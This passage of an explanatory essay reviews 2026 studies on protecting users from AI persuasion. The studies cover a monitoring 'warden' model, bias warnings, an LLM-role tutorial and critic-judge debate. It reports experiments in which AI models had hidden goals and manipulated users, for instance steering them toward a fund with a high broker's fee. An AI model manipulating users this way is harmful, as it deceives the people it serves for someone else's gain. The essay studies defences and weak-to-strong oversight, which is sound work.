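A second AI can also help by warning the user of manipulation, rather than by arguing the opposite case. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a "warden", an AI that reads a user's conversation with another AI and can send the user private notes, but can't block or change anything. They instructed it to stay silent unless it saw signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt or mounting pressure, and then to explain the problem in two or three sentences and suggest one action.

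The experiment had 120 participants, about half of them with a warden. Each had four conversations with an AI, in which they chose between two job candidates, gave a coding assistant access to files, picked a business plan and invested in a fund. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee, and was honest in the other two.

The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. The 19-point reduction in the hiring scenario could have been due to chance.

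The warden also interfered with honest advice. In harmless conversations, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden, which sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering. Some of the decisions counted as wrong weren't bad ones, such as when people refused a reasonable request for access to a folder but offered to upload the necessary files instead.

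Because its effect on manipulation was about four times as large, the warden did more than make people distrust everything. But most conversations with assistants are presumably harmless. If m is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m), or m > 20%.

This threshold assumes that every bad decision is equally harmful. A warden could be worthwhile at a much lower share if it prevented someone from losing their savings and only occasionally made them too cautious about a shared folder. The threshold is also very rough, because the figure for harmless conversations comes from only about 240 of them.

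Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI models playing the users. The warden cut the manipulative AI's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but reduced good decisions in harmless conversations by 14.8 points. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 40%.

In the simulations, manipulation succeeded 10.8% of the time when the warden was as capable as the manipulator, and 13.5% when it was only as capable as the simulated user it was protecting. The warden in the experiment on people was also an older and weaker model than the manipulator. Recognising manipulation apparently takes less ability than manipulating well, which is encouraging for people who will have to rely on a cheaper AI to monitor a more capable one.

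The warden's explanations seem to have helped. The manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points higher when the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky than when it could explain why. This comparison used simulated users, who followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so it needs repeating with people.

In these scenarios, users had the facts they needed, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds. The warden could help by sending them back to those facts, as when it told one investor to stick to her own calculations. The woman who got the fluent answer about ibuprofen has no such facts to return to. The answer also applies no pressure, so a warden looking for guilt and urgency would have no reason to interrupt. Noticing that the answer left out the kidneys would require some knowledge of pharmacology, and a weak warden might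 be no better at that than a weak assistant.

### Warning people that an AI is biased

A written warning costs much less than a second AI. Labelling sponsored books did little to protect shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study, but a warning about political bias had a larger effect in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), by DiGiuseppe and Robison. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

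Before the conversation, one group read nothing and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group also read true statements about political donations and comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

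People who saw no warning moved 1.20 points away from their mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22.1% of them abandoned the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning. The general notice had no detectable effect, so the vague disclaimers beneath suppliers' chatbots may do little to protect people.

The successful warning made ChatGPT less able to correct people's mistakes. It stated only which side the AI was supposedly on, which didn't help people judge whether ChatGPT was right about immigration or rent control. People responded by writing more and arguing back more, and they came away trusting AI chatbots slightly less in general.

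In the earlier example, the assistant's yes tripled the woman's odds that ibuprofen was safe. If a warning led her to only double the odds, it would weaken a correct yes as much as a wrong one. Whether that helped her would depend on how often the assistant was wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't have ChatGPT argue for any of the misconceptions, so their experiment can't show how well the same warning would protect people from false claims. Since the warning made true claims less persuasive, it would probably give some protection against false ones too.

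A warning like this can improve judgement only if its writer knows where the assistant is unreliable. A pharmacist who had tested the assistant could write, "This assistant often misses interactions between painkillers and blood pressure tablets", which would make the woman more doubtful about ibuprofen but not about recipes. The kind of warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested requires no such knowledge, so a political opponent of the supplier could write it.

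### Teaching people how AI systems work

Education might remove the need to warn people each time. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues tested a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. Participants predict the next word, imitate good answers and choose between replies to earn a reward, as in RLHF. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals.

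The researchers assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated reason, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have been. The result only just reached statistical significance, and participants knew that they wouldn't really have to pay.

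People resisted the charity as well as the apparent scam, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to create general resistance without teaching people to tell good requests from bad ones. They see hopeful signs among people who agreed to pay. Those who had taken the tutorial offered the charity more on average than those who hadn't ($71.81 against $62.45) and the apparent scammer less ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they could differ because the tutorial changed who agreed to pay.

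The researchers are also encouraged that people who had taken the tutorial rated the chatbot as more truthful in the hotel scenario. This is odd evidence of better judgement, because the chatbot was steering people towards particular hotels. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted persuasion.

None of the three requests had a correct answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the tutorial helps people recognise false claims. There is little reason to expect it to help them judge claims about ibuprofen, because people don't learn how the drug affects the kidneys by learning how RLHF works.

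### What the critic and the judge each have to do

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in most earlier experiments, the proposer and critic didn't have to defend positions they thought were wrong.

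The researchers tried five combinations of models. In three, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer. The rate of wrongly rejected solutions barely changed, so the judges had become better at telling right from wrong. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked less and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently.

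Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, one short criticism could be enough for the woman without a full debate, provided the critic knows more than she does and she checks its claims.

A pharmacist, or an AI with access to a reliable drug reference, could write that criticism, pointing out that the answer leaves out the kidneys and referring the woman to the section on other medicines in the ibuprofen leaflet. She can check whether the leaflet mentions her father's tablets or medicines for high blood pressure without understanding how either drug works. If the critic had invented the danger, she would have a good chance of finding that out too.
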